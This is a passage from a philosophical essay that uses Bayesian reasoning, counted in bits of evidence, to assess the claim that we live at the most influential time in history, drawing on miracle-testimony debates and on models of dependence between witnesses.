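Mogensen would replace the assumption in the hypothesis with the claim that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which someone worried about extinction can accept. This is fairer to Parfit and allows the higher prior. But that prior comes from ranking the people who will actually live, regardless of how much any of them can achieve. If an asteroid that nobody could deflect were about to end humanity, this century would still be the most influential one left. Neither 1/E(N) nor E(1/N) measures whether people alive now can turn a short future into a long one, which is what a donor wants to know.

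Counting people who have already died would lower the prior again. Even if nobody comes after us, the prior for being among the million most influential people of all time would be at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen gives two reasons why this does little to support MacAskill's argument. Donors can only send money forward in time, so past people matter only as evidence of how influence is changing. MacAskill also maintains that the present is more influential than any earlier time.

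A claim about the near future can have a high prior without any appeal to extinction. MacAskill considers a claim that compares us only with the people of the next thousand years. This century is one of ten in that period, so its prior is 1 in 10. Reaching 10% therefore takes no evidence, and reaching 50% takes 3.2 bits (own calculation). This is arguably the comparison a donor needs, if money cannot be passed on for longer than that. However, much of the evidence is weaker for this claim, because the usual reasons for thinking our time special, such as fast economic growth, apply about equally well to the next few centuries, as MacAskill notes.

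### Being unsure which rule is right

Nobody has proved that any of these rules is correct, and a person who is unsure should average over them. The average cannot be much lower than its highest component allows. Suppose you give 99% credence to a rule that makes the hypothesis astronomically improbable, and 1% to a rule that gives it 1 in 100. Your overall prior is then

0.99 × (almost nothing) + 0.01 × 0.01 > 1/10,000

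Starting from a probability of 1 in 10,000, it takes 10.1 bits of evidence to reach 10%. To keep the overall prior at one in a hundred million, your credence in the more generous rule could be no higher than one in a million (own calculations). You would have to be very confident about a question in the foundations of probability to set it that low.

Ord made a more general version of this argument with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses, among other cases, the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. When an argument concludes that some event has a tiny probability, the figure holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the event and A the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is

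P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

If P(X | A) is small enough, the second term dominates. Suppose self-sampling gives this century one chance in a hundred trillion, the figure for a trillion trillion people. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the hypothesis has a probability of 1 in 100 if it is. The overall prior is then 1 in 100,000, a billion times higher (own example). A chance of 1 in 1,000 seems low for an argument of this type, given that the first public version of this calculation contained a fairly obvious error.

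Even if the argument from self-sampling is unsound, its conclusion may be true, so somebody who doubts self-sampling still needs a reason to set the alternative starting probability at 1 in 100. That probability must also be for the same claim. If a rule gives a high probability only because it includes short futures, it does not raise the probability of being influential in a vast one.

The past should also change your credence in each rule. Suppose you start with 1% credence in Ord's population-weighted prior and 99% in self-sampling with a vast future, which made a quiet past nearly certain. Ord's prior gave a quiet past only a 1 in 8 chance, so your credence in Ord's prior should fall to about 0.13%. Its contribution to the overall prior then falls from 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 33,000 (own calculations). This loss of 3 bits weakens the argument from uncertainty, though the argument still rules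 out the most extreme priors.

How much this matters depends on which extreme one starts from. Someone who expects a hundred trillion people already gives this century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential, and adding 1 in 33,000 hardly changes that. For someone who expects a trillion trillion, the same addition cuts the evidence needed to reach 10% from 43.3 bits to 11.8 (own calculation). I therefore doubt that anyone should adopt the 43.3-bit requirement unless they are nearly certain of both the rule and the size of the future population.

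### Counting each fact once

Under the chain rule, a fact already used to set the prior adds no further bits. With so many priors available, it is easy to choose a high one and then double-count the evidence that helped make it high.

Ord's prior already uses several such facts, including the length of human history so far and, in its weighted form, the large share of all people ever born who are alive today. The argument for a declining prior also uses the point that an early catastrophe or takeover prevents a later one. Somebody who starts from 1 in 40 has already counted these facts. For them, the argument that Buck Shlegeris and others make from how early in history we live is new evidence only to the extent that it goes beyond what the prior assumed.

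The same applies to the 10% chance of extinction in Mogensen's example. A person who knew nothing about our time would have no reason to choose that figure. If a person chooses it because of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, they have already included those dangers in the prior and cannot count them again as evidence for the hypothesis. To use them as evidence instead, they should start with the extinction risk they would have estimated without knowing about any modern weapon.

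MacAskill prefers to start with a low probability and treat all facts about our place in history as evidence. That approach is sound, and it need not give a lower answer. Moving from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 40 takes 8 bits, so someone who starts with the self-sampling prior and thinks our place in history provides 8 bits of evidence reaches Ord's prior. Starting from Ord's prior and adding the same 8 bits would count that evidence twice, raising the probability from 2.5% to 87% (own calculation).

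## A dealt pack of cards and a stranger's name

Someone who starts with a probability of one in a hundred million that we live at the most influential time in history needs 23.4 bits of evidence to raise it to 1 in 10. MacAskill calls evidence this strong extraordinary, yet people receive stronger evidence whenever a stranger tells them his name. We need to know why an introduction is such good evidence to judge whether arguments about our own time could be as strong.

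### What an introduction is worth

The example comes from Mark Xu's blog post *Strong Evidence is Common*. Someone once asked Xu his name, and he said "Mark Xu". He guesses that the person would then have bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence said the same. He puts the prior odds of someone having that name at 1 to 1,000,000, which he thinks is generous. Moving from those odds to 20 to 1 takes a Bayes factor of 20 million, or about 24 bits of evidence. The same factor would raise the probability of a claim from one in a hundred million to about 17% (own calculation).

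Xu finds similarly strong evidence in a Wikipedia page that names a country's capital, and in a person's statement that they can juggle. He suspects that people overlook such cases because they choose moderate numbers when they work through Bayes' rule explicitly. In *Three Things I've Learned About Bayes' Rule*, he admits that his own estimates tend to fall between 1:100 and 100:1, which is less than 7 bits in either direction. He also defends this habit on the grounds that anyone confused enough to do the calculation probably doesn't have strong evidence. This defence should worry people who calculate the probability of the hinge of history hypothesis, because it suggests that their own evidence is weak.

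Duncan Sabien, in a comment on Xu's post, said it was false that a mere assertion had provided 24 bits of evidence. Rob Bensinger asked in reply whether the prior and posterior odds don't already determine how strong the evidence was. They do, but the resulting figure is only as accurate as the posterior. This isn't much of a problem for names, because most people roughly agree on how far to trust an introduction. But people disagree about the posterior for the hinge of history hypothesis, so we have to estimate the Bayes factor directly.

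Doing this for the name shows where the 24 bits come from (own calculation). Odds of 20 to 1 mean that about one introduction in 21 gives a name that differs from the licence. The false-alarm rate is the probability that somebody who is *not* called Mark Xu would say "Mark Xu". A person who gives a wrong name has about a million to choose from, so the rate is about 1 in 21 million. Of the 24 bits, 20 come from the number of wrong names available, and only 4 from how rarely people give a wrong name.

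A stranger's word is much weaker evidence when he could give only one false answer. In *Weak Evidence is Common*, a parody of Xu's post, somebody asks the narrator whether he is evil, and he says no. The prior odds that he is evil are 1 to 10. Most evil people would also have said no, so his answer doesn't even halve those odds and provides less than one bit of evidence. A commenter on the parody adds that the same "no" is fairly strong evidence that the narrator speaks English. The number of bits an observation provides depends on the claim one is testing.

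Another of Xu's readers, Ronny Fernandez, suggests that a claim is extraordinary only if its prior probability is well below one in a million. The hinge of history hypothesis meets that standard on all of MacAskill's figures, but a low prior alone does not make a claim hard to establish. MacAskill gives the example of shuffling a pack of cards and dealing it face up in a row. There are 52 factorial possible orders (52 × 51 × 50 and so on down to 1), so the prior probability of the order on the table is about 1 in 10⁶⁸, or −226 bits. One look at the cards should still make you fairly confident of the order. If you misread a row of cards one time in a hundred, that look provides 232 bits of evidence (own calculation).

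### Claims that are improbable because they are specific

McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that witnesses should often lose credibility when they report something very improbable, but not when the outcome has a low prior only because it is specific. In a fair lottery, for example, some ticket had to win, and every ticket was equally unlikely to.

A simple model shows why (own example). A lottery has N tickets, and a friend tells you the winning number. He is right with probability r, and when he is wrong he is equally likely to name any of the other N − 1 tickets. His false-alarm rate for any given number is therefore (1 − r)/(N − 1), and

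Bayes factor = r ÷ (1 − r)/(N − 1) = (N − 1) × r/(1 − r)

The prior odds that this ticket won are 1 to N − 1. Multiplying the two gives

posterior odds = r/(1 − r)

If your friend is right 99% of the time, you should be 99% confident in the number he gives, whether the lottery had a thousand tickets or a billion. The particular number he names gives you no reason to doubt him, because a truthful friend and a mistaken one are equally likely to name it. In each case the probability is 1/N, where N is the number of tickets.

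Now suppose there are a million tickets and your friend says the winning number is his own. He is still right 99% of the time, but half of his false reports are claims to have won. His false-alarm rate for this number is therefore 0.5%, which gives a Bayes factor of only 198. The probability that he won is about 1 in 5,000, so your confidence in his report falls from 99% to 0.02%.

The same man makes both reports, and each concerns an event with a prior of one in a million. He would falsely report a win 1 time in 100 million for a stranger's ticket and 1 time in 200 for his own. Even so, his claim to have won makes it 198 times as probable that he did. This fits another of McGrew's points, that testimony can substantially confirm a claim even when it lowers the credibility of the witness.

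### What makes a claim fishy

MacAskill agrees that people can rightly overcome tiny priors, but he thinks the hinge of history hypothesis is a different kind of case. He compares it to dealing a shuffled pack in perfect order, from the 2 to the ace of clubs, then the 2 to the ace of diamonds, and so on. Perfect order is exactly as improbable as any other order, but he calls it "fishy" as well. A claim is fishy when there is a rival explanation that is not wildly improbable and on which we would be fairly likely to observe the same thing. The idea comes from the philosopher Paul Horwich, who wrote in 1982 of "surprising" events. For the cards, the rival explanation is that nobody shuffled them (≫ means "is much greater than"):

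P(not shuffled) × P(perfect order | not shuffled) ≫ P(shuffled) × P(perfect order | shuffled)

If only one pack in a million goes unshuffled, and half of those are in perfect order, the left side is 1 in 2 million and the right side is still about 1 in 10⁶⁸ (own calculation).

Names can be fishy too. One commenter on Xu's post would have been suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the name of Singapore's first prime minister. Suppose that one person in a million has this name, that one in a thousand gives a false name as a joke, and that one in a hundred of those jokers picks Lee Kuan Yew. Jokers then outnumber real Lee Kuan Yews by ten to one, so there is only about a 9% chance that someone who gives this name really has it (own example).

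For the hinge of history hypothesis, MacAskill's rival explanation is a mistake in his own thinking:

P(I am reasoning poorly) × P(it seems I live at the hinge of history | I am reasoning poorly) ≫ P(I am reasoning correctly) × P(it seems I live at the hinge of history | I am reasoning correctly)

He gives two reasons why poor reasoning would lead to this conclusion in particular. One is salience, because people see current events much more easily than they can imagine future technologies and institutions. The other is confirmation bias, because people like himself and Parfit want the world to do more to prevent extinction, and it would suit them if others believed the risk was high. He adds that people have a poor record of judging which events matter in the long run, and concludes that the evidence is "almost certainly a false positive".

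His historical example of salience is Li Si, an adviser in the Chinese state of Qin, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". It is a weak example of a false alarm, because Qin did conquer its rivals, in 221 BC, so Li Si was right about the opportunity. He was also trying to talk a king into a war, and advocates exaggerate for reasons other than salience.

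The prior determines whether the inequality holds and by how much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that you are reasoning poorly, and that poor reasoners reach this conclusion one time in ten. The left side is then 1%. If correct reasoners reach the conclusion only when it is true, the right side is 90% of the prior. With a prior of 1 in 100 million, the left side is about a million times as large as the right. With 1 in 10,000, the more generous self-sampling prior for this century, it is 111 times as large. With Ord's population-weighted prior of 1 in 40, the right side is 2.25% and the inequality is false (own calculations). Someone who rejects MacAskill's prior therefore needs a further argument to accept the inequality.

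Fishiness also overlaps with MacAskill's complaint that the arguments for the hypothesis are informal. He presents the two separately, but both are reasons to expect persuasive arguments even if the hypothesis were false. A reader who has already given the arguments a low Bayes factor because people reason badly about such things shouldn't lower it again because the conclusion is fishy.

The comparison to cards has a further difficulty. Someone who sees a pack dealt in perfect order usually accepts what he sees and gives up the assumption that the pack was shuffled, which is what made the order so improbable. The matching assumption about history is that every century is equally likely to be the most influential. Faced with strong evidence that our time is special, one could give up that assumption instead of doubting the evidence, and conclude that influence is concentrated in the early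 part of history.

MacAskill could answer that eyesight is much more reliable than judgement about the distant future. Anybody who doubts the cards can look again, which isn't possible with a century's influence. This is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion depend on whether our judgement about the long run is even less reliable than the assumption of equal chances, which the comparison with cards can't settle.

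### The limit set by false alarms

A Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. Evidence with a false-alarm rate of f therefore provides at most log₂(1/f) bits, which is 6.6 bits for a rate of 1%. The table shows the highest posterior probability that different rates allow under three priors (own calculations). The prior of one in a hundred million covers both which century is the most influential and which people in it are, while the other two priors cover only the century.

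| False-alarm rate | Most bits possible | From 1 in 100 million | From 1 in 10,000 | From 1 in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.6 | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 3,300 | 7% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 96% |
| 1 in 11 million | 23.4 | 10% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The limit applies to the evidence as a whole, however many items it contains and however convincing each one is. Suppose an argument would provide 100 bits of evidence if its author had made no mistake. Suppose that if the conclusion is false, there is a 1% chance that a mistake would have produced the same argument anyway. The false-alarm rate is then at least 1%, so the argument provides at most 6.6 bits. Adding more steps of the same quality does not help unless they make that mistake less likely.

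This limit applies to one of Xu's examples. He writes that to be 50% sure of being among the top 1% of stock-market traders, you need evidence of only 200 to 1, which might be easy to get. (99 to 1 is enough.) Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replies that even an excellent year is not strong evidence, because markets behave in the same way for long periods and a strategy that suits one period may do no better than average in the next. If one ordinary trader in ten has such a year, the Bayes factor is at most 10, and a trader who has one can be no more than 9% sure of being in the top 1% (own calculation). The claim that someone is an exceptional trader has a much higher prior than the claim that his name is Mark Xu, but it is harder to establish because luck can produce the same results as skill.

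Marcello Herreshoff, another commenter, describes a limit on how certain one can become. Suppose one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery of some random victim's driving licence. You can't be more than 99.9% sure that the man in front of you is Mark Xu, however many licences you inspect. Herreshoff concludes that very large Bayes factors often make an obscure claim worth considering, but much more rarely make a plausible claim nearly certain.

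This distinction seems at first to favour the hinge of history hypothesis. MacAskill's target is only 1 in 10, so the evidence would only have to make an obscure claim worth considering, as an introduction does for a name. But the Bayes factor in the forged licence example is so large only because each thief picks a victim at random. If they all impersonated Mark Xu, a licence in his name would nearly always be a forgery.

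### Random order or perfect order

The hypothesis resembles the random order in one respect. If history has 10,000 centuries, one of them has to be the most influential, and this century's prior is low only because there are so many others. Suppose people can identify the most influential century with 90% reliability, and their mistakes fall evenly on the others. If they name this century, we should be 90% confident that they are right, by the same calculation as for the lottery. The 13.3 bits against any particular century would be no more of an obstacle than the 226 bits against a particular order of the cards.

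But the people who name this century also live in it. If salience works as MacAskill describes, mistaken people in other centuries would tend to name their own too, like the friend who claims to have won the lottery. Suppose people still name their own century 90% of the time when it is the most influential, but also 5% of the time when it is not. The Bayes factor falls to 18, and the probability that this century is the most influential falls from 90% to about 0.2% (own calculations).

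MacAskill's comparison with the perfect order is therefore the better one, as long as he is right that people favour their own time, a claim that evidence could count against. A test that most centuries fail would help. Suppose somebody had written down in advance what a uniquely influential century would look like, and almost every century since had plainly failed to fit the description. If this century then fitted it, salience could not easily explain the match. The description has to come first because any order of cards can look special to someone who invents the pattern after the deal.

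Confirmation bias would matter less if people who had hoped the hypothesis was false came to accept it. But if historians found that many past generations had equally good arguments for their own importance, the hypothesis would look even more like the pack dealt in perfect order.

The plain facts about our time that support the hypothesis are not open to this suspicion. Our belief that nuclear weapons exist, for example, does not depend on salience, and such facts are about as secure as a look at the cards. False alarms arise when we infer from those facts that no other century will matter as much. Raising the probability of that conclusion from 1 in 10,000 to 10% requires that equally persuasive evidence would appear in at most one in about 1,100 centuries for which the conclusion was false (own calculation). Written history covers only about fifty centuries, so even a record with no false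 alarms could not establish a rate that low without some further reason to think such mistakes are rare.

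## Witnesses to a miracle: how independence is estimated

Whether many modest arguments can overcome a tiny prior depends on how independent the arguments are. Since the eighteenth century, philosophers and mathematicians have debated whether many witnesses who agree can establish a miracle, which is a problem of the same form.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume started the debate in 1748, when he wrote that testimony cannot establish a miracle unless it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. He also thought that no number of witnesses could meet this condition, because our experience of nature is uniform, while we know that people sometimes lie or make mistakes.

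### Babbage's six witnesses

The English mathematician Charles Babbage, in *Chapter X. On Hume's Argument against Miracles*, part of his *Ninth Bridgewater Treatise* (second edition, 1838), accepts Hume's condition but argues that witnesses can meet it. Determining which of two improbabilities is greater requires a calculation, which Hume did not do.

Babbage compares our experience of death to drawing balls from an urn and getting a black one every time. He puts the odds against a dead man returning to life at 200 billion to 1, which is what Laplace's rule gives after about 200 billion deaths without a resurrection (own calculation). His prior therefore comes from the same kind of reasoning that Ord applies to centuries.

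Babbage then imagines witnesses who are right 99 times in 100 and are "absolutely unknown to and unconnected with each other". In 10,000 pairs of statements, two such witnesses are both right 9,801 times, disagree 198 times and are both wrong once. Each further witness divides the chance of a joint error by 100, so six are all wrong one time in a trillion. He concludes that false testimony from all six is five times as improbable as the miracle.

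His arithmetic is correct, though the comparison does not quite give the probability of the miracle, and he says that the exact values require a further principle. In bits, the sum looks like this (own calculation):

- prior: −37.5 bits
- one witness: log₂(0.99/0.01) = 6.6 bits
- six witnesses: 39.8 bits

The total is 2.2 bits in favour of the miracle, or odds of 4.7 to 1, a probability of 82%. With five witnesses, the probability would be below 5%, and with seven it would be 99.8%.

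Babbage showed that enough independent witnesses can always make a miracle more likely than not, provided each is right more often than wrong. If each were right only 51% of the time, it would take 651 of them. For a prior of one in a hundred million, four of his better witnesses would raise the probability to 49% (own calculations).

The argument depends on the witnesses being unconnected. The English logician John Venn objected in 1888 that one can seldom rule out collusion, and that its effect "can never be submitted to numerical calculation". The statistician William Kruskal gave the advice "Do not multiply lightly" at the end of a 1988 study of combined testimony.

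### Thirteen disciples and a factor of 10⁴⁴

Both warnings appear in *The Argument from Miracles*, by the philosophers Timothy and Lydia McGrew (2009). The paper applies Bayes factors to the resurrection of Jesus and multiplies them on a very large scale. Lydia McGrew also made the argument about lottery reports in the previous section. The table gives the McGrews' estimates and our conversion of them into bits.

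| Evidence | Bayes factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Women's testimony about the empty tomb and seeing Jesus alive | 10² | 6.6 |
| Thirteen disciples' testimony, and their willingness to die for it | 10³⁹ | 129.6 |
| Conversion of Paul | 10³ | 10.0 |
| Total | 10⁴⁴ | 146.2 |

The McGrews state that this would overcome a prior of 10⁻⁴⁰ and leave a probability above 0.9999. This is correct, since the posterior odds are 10,000 to 1. Nearly nine tenths of the bits of evidence come from the thirteen disciples, each of whom has a factor of 1,000. The McGrews multiply these factors as if the testimonies were independent.

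The calculation also assumes that the gospels and Acts are as reliable as ordinary histories on non-miraculous matters, and that they accurately record what the disciples claimed. The McGrews acknowledge that we learn little from it if these assumptions are false. In a 2025 addendum they withdrew their endorsement of a survey by Gary Habermas, which they had cited to show that most scholars accept that the disciples made these claims. They now doubt that most sceptical scholars accept this, but maintain that their argument never depended crucially on the survey.

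Brian Blais, who blogs about probability and religion, redoes the calculation with fifteen items at 1,000 to 1 each, a slight rounding up. If the last fourteen follow from the first, they add no evidence, and the combined factor falls from 10⁴⁵ to 1,000, or 10 bits. He then supposes that each later item has only some chance of depending on the first. He concludes that the slightest doubt about independence ruins the case, even with a prior of one in 10 billion, which he considers generous.

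That conclusion holds only under some assumptions. The result is very sensitive to how probable each testimony was if the resurrection happened, which the McGrews do not state. If each testimony was certain, a 1% chance of dependence per item still leaves a combined factor of 10³⁰, and the chance must reach 32% to lower the factor to 10 billion. If each had a probability of only 1%, a 0.5% chance of dependence per item is enough to lower the factor to 10 billion. These figures treat the doubts about different items as separate. If each testimony was certain, a single 1% chance that all fourteen later witnesses copied the first lowers the factor to 100,000, far below the 10³⁰ left by separate 1% doubts (own calculations).

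Blais also tries a model of partial dependence and gets the same result. In Blais, in *Response Bayes, Skeptics, and the Resurrection*, a later reply to critics, he calls both models toys but takes confidence from their agreement. They agree because they are the same model. Let d be the probability of an item on its own and β the chance that it is independent. The first model gives the item, once the first is known, a probability of

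βd + (1 − β)

and the second, where α is the degree of dependence, gives

d + α(1 − d) = (1 − α)d + α

These are identical when α = 1 − β (own calculation). Blais has counted one piece of evidence twice, the mistake he warns against.

### How dependence can strengthen evidence

In *Brian Blais's attempt to model dependence*, McGrew (2025) argues that Blais misuses the rule for averaging probabilities in his second model. This objection fails because the formula is a correct average with weights 1 − α and α. Her other main objection is sound. Blais assumes that the items depend on one another equally whether or not the miracle happened, but the difference in dependence between the two cases is what matters.

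To see why, let S be the probability of all the items together divided by the product of their separate probabilities. If they are independent, S is 1, and if they tend to occur together, it is greater. Then

joint Bayes factor = product of the separate Bayes factors × S(if true) ÷ S(if false)

Dependence weakens the evidence only if S is greater when the claim is false than when it is true. Collusion has this effect because witnesses who are telling the truth have less need to coordinate their stories.

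Dependence can also strengthen evidence. Suppose you suspect that two colleagues, Ana and Tom, share a car, and each works from home one day in five (own example). If they share a car, they choose the same days, and if not, they choose independently. Learning that Ana is at home today is no evidence, since the probability is 20% either way. But given that she is, Tom is five times as likely to be at home too if they share a car, so learning that he is adds 2.3 bits of evidence that they do. Neither fact would be evidence alone, and together they are evidence only because sharing a car would make them depend on each other.

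McGrew gives the example of an apple. If the apple is real, seeing it makes you expect to feel it when you reach out. If you are hallucinating, the link between sight and touch is weaker. This is why Macbeth tries to grasp the dagger he sees.

The McGrews argue that the disciples' testimony has this helpful kind of dependence. News that one disciple had been executed would normally frighten the others into silence, especially if they knew the story was false. If the disciples instead encouraged one another to stand firm, the best explanation is that each had strong evidence of his own, since a liar facing death has little reason to be moved by another liar's courage. The McGrews conclude that multiplying the factors understates the strength of the evidence.

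This is a reasonable argument against a deliberate fraud. It does not protect a factor of 10³⁹, because a rare explanation that covers all thirteen disciples at once is enough to bring it down. The McGrews themselves consider one, which they call O*: God sent the disciples visions that were just like meeting Jesus in the flesh, although his body stayed dead. O* makes the testimony as probable as the resurrection does, so

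joint Bayes factor ≤ 1 ÷ P(O* | no resurrection)

The McGrews put the probability of O* below 1 in 1,000 when they discuss a single disciple. If it were 1 in a million, the thirteen testimonies together could have a factor of at most a million, or 20 bits. For the factor to stay at 10³⁹, the probability of O* must be below 10⁻³⁹ (own calculations). The McGrews call such explanations enormously improbable, but an explanation can fit that description and still be far more probable than 10⁻³⁹.

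Blais also objects that a miracle story should lower our confidence in the author who reports it, so we cannot hold that author's reliability fixed. If a man at a party seemed to be a competent Harvard-trained astronomer, but then told you earnestly that aliens had abducted his friend, you would begin to doubt what he had told you about himself rather than trust him and conclude that his friend must have said so. Lydia McGrew answers that she relies on the author only for what the witnesses *claimed*, and that there is nothing miraculous in making a claim.

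McGrew has also studied how witnesses lose credibility. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, she discusses Henry, a man who tells story after story about meeting celebrities. He becomes unbelievable because the stories concern separate unlikely events. The low prior of each event would not be enough on its own to discredit him. In her 2025 paper on low priors, she argues that when several independent witnesses tell the same story, their agreement can "give back" credibility that one of them lost.

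Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 (own example). Each witness has a 90% chance of being reliable, and reliable witnesses always tell the truth. Unreliable ones report the event 10% of the time, whether or not it happened. When one witness reports the event, its probability rises from 0.1% to 8%, and the probability that she is reliable falls from 90% to 8%. If a second, independent witness agrees, the event becomes 89% probable and the first witness is 88% likely to be reliable. If the second witness merely repeats the first, both figures stay at 8%. Agreement restores credibility only to the extent that the witnesses are independent, so this argument cannot be used to show that they are.

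### Two models of dependence

O* is an example of a shared error, one mistake or bias that would produce several items of evidence at once. Suppose that each of n items is certain if the claim is true. If the claim is false, there is a probability f that a shared error produces all of them. Otherwise they are independent, and each appears with probability 1/k. Then

joint Bayes factor = 1 ÷ [f + (1 − f)/kⁿ]

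As n grows, the second term vanishes and the factor approaches 1/f. The fifteen trials that would meet MacAskill's requirement provide 23.8 bits of evidence if they are independent, but only 6.6 if f is 1%. With a 1% chance of a shared error, Babbage's six witnesses together would be worth about as much as one (own calculations).

This model assumes that the error is all or nothing and affects every item. The limit would not apply to an item that the error could not have produced, so one argument of a really different kind can add more evidence than ten more of the same kind.

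Another model treats the items as measurements with partly overlapping errors. Every pair of errors has the same correlation r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for identical ones. Averaging n independent measurements divides the variance of the error by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

where σ² is the variance of one error. This equals the variance from a smaller number of independent measurements, the effective number of items:

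effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler published this result in 1985. When r = 0.3, fifteen items count as 2.9 independent ones, and adding more items can never raise the count above 1/r, or 3.3. The formula assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), that all items are equally accurate, and that the correlations are the same whether the claim is true or false. It therefore leaves out the helpful kind of dependence that the McGrews describe.

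The table compares the models for items worth 3 to 1 each (own calculations).

| Number of items | Bits if independent | Bits with a shared error, f = 1% | Bits with equal correlation, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 3.6 |
| 15 | 23.8 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 79.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 |

In both models, the first few items provide most of the evidence. Going from fifteen items to fifty adds less than half a bit, so once a list is moderately long, looking for a way to rule out the shared error is more useful than looking for another argument.

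The models can give very different totals for the same evidence. In the shared-error example, the correlation between any two items when the claim is false is only 0.02. With that correlation, the formula for the effective number counts fifteen items as nearly twelve, which gives more than 18 bits, but the true figure is 6.6 bits (own calculation). A rare error that affects every item at once barely shows up when items are compared in pairs, so most of the total may be wrong even when the measured correlation is low.

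### When unanimity lowers confidence

In both models, further agreement adds less and less evidence for the claim but never counts against it. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that further agreement can count against a claim when we would expect honest sources to disagree sometimes.

Gunn and colleagues' main example is the police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a line of people. In experiments they cite, witnesses missed the culprit 48% of the time when he was present. When he was absent, they picked somebody 80% of the time, so with six people in the line, an innocent suspect has about a 13% chance of being chosen. Gunn and colleagues assume that a small fraction of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased parade has a 90% chance of picking him, whether or not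 he is guilty. The prior probability of guilt is 50%. The table shows the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect (own calculations from their figures).

| Witnesses, all in agreement | No parades biased | 1 in 10,000 biased | 1 in 100 biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 88% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 90% | 52% |

If one identity parade in a hundred is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt peaks at three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. After thirteen, the court is almost as unsure as it was before hearing any. Each witness at a fair parade has only a 52% chance of recognising a guilty suspect, so some of the thirteen would fail to identify him. A long unanimous run is therefore much more likely at a biased parade, where identifications are not evidence of guilt. A mixed result would be better evidence,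 because it would show that the parade was fair.

Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin tried most capital cases with 23 judges, and the Talmud records that if all of them voted to convict, the defendant went free. The researchers fit a similar model to this rule, but warn that their exact curves are unlikely to be right because judges talk to one another.

Confidence keeps falling only if the biased process is completely uninformative. If the process still favours the truth slightly, confidence drops at first, then rises as the weaker evidence accumulates. If every honest source would agree anyway, as in our shared-error model, unanimity is not a sign of bias. Agreement should worry us most when the question is hard and competent people would normally differ.

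Another of their examples shows that a shared error can matter even when mathematics guarantees independence. Computer security often relies on a test for prime numbers that wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time. Repeating it 64 times should reduce the risk to 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a stray cosmic ray can flip one bit in the computer's memory and make the program accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of this at 2.6 in 10 trillion over a month. This limits the evidence to about 42 bits instead of 128 (own conversion), however often the test runs. Error-correcting memory removes most of the problem.

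### Estimating dependence

The models require a value for f or r, and there are three main ways to get one.

The most general method is to take the items of evidence in turn and ask how surprising each would be to someone who knew the earlier ones. McGrew, in *Finessing Independent Attestation*, stresses that one should ask this assuming the claim is *false*. In her example, two witnesses to a bank robbery both describe a mole on the robber's face, and a suspect named Jones has such a mole. If Jones is innocent, their agreement would be a remarkable coincidence had the witnesses never spoken, but unsurprising if the second had overheard the first and unconsciously added the mole to his own memory.

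To put this in bits, we estimate how probable the second report was given the first, both if Jones is guilty and if he is innocent, as with the two newspapers. These estimates come from judgement, but we can check them for consistency. By the chain rule, the total must be the same whatever order we take the items in, so someone who gets 12 bits in one order and 6 in another has made a mistake.

Independence can also be estimated by tracing common sources, which requires fewer numbers. The theologian William Lane Craig counts a passage in Paul's first letter to the Corinthians as independent evidence that the tomb of Jesus was empty. Lydia McGrew, who also believes in the resurrection, disagrees because Paul probably learned of it from the apostles, and the gospel of Mark may draw on the same people. If they were wrong, both texts would repeat the error. Two texts can therefore provide only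 one piece of evidence even if, as with Paul and Mark, one was not copied from the other.

Differences between accounts can be evidence of independence, but only if they come from separate access to the facts. If two women each described the tomb from her own visit, differing details suggest two sources. McGrew contrasts this with Michael Licona's suggestion that Matthew and Luke may have embellished one brief tradition about the birth of Jesus. The two stories would then differ because Matthew and Luke invented different details, and everything the stories share would come from the one tradition. The same test applies to philosophical arguments, which may rest on a common premise even when their examples and vocabulary differ.

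One can sometimes estimate the probability of a possible shared cause directly. *Was the Resurrection a Conspiracy?* (2025) adapts a method for assessing conspiracy theories, using the number of people who claimed to be witnesses and how long they kept to their story. If each of thirteen conspirators had a 1% chance of confessing in any year, the chance that nobody confessed in thirty years would be 2% (own example). Such a calculation only tests whether the witnesses were sincere, because people who share an honest mistake have nothing to confess and can go on agreeing indefinitely.

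The most objective way to estimate independence is to measure how often the sources have been wrong together. Suppose two forecasters answered the same 200 questions and each got 10% wrong (own example). If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on two questions. If both were wrong on eleven, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and their agreement counts as much as that of about 1.3 independent forecasters.

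This method requires many questions with known answers, and it can easily miss a rare shared error. An error that occurs in one case in a hundred has a 61% chance of not appearing in fifty cases (own calculation). The past questions must also resemble the new one. Forecasters who err separately about next year's elections may all make the same mistake about the next thousand years. Nobody has a set of settled cases about which century was the most influential in history, so for the hinge of history hypothesis, we have to estimate dependence by tracing sources and asking how surprising each argument is given the others.

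## Living early, on one planet, during fast growth

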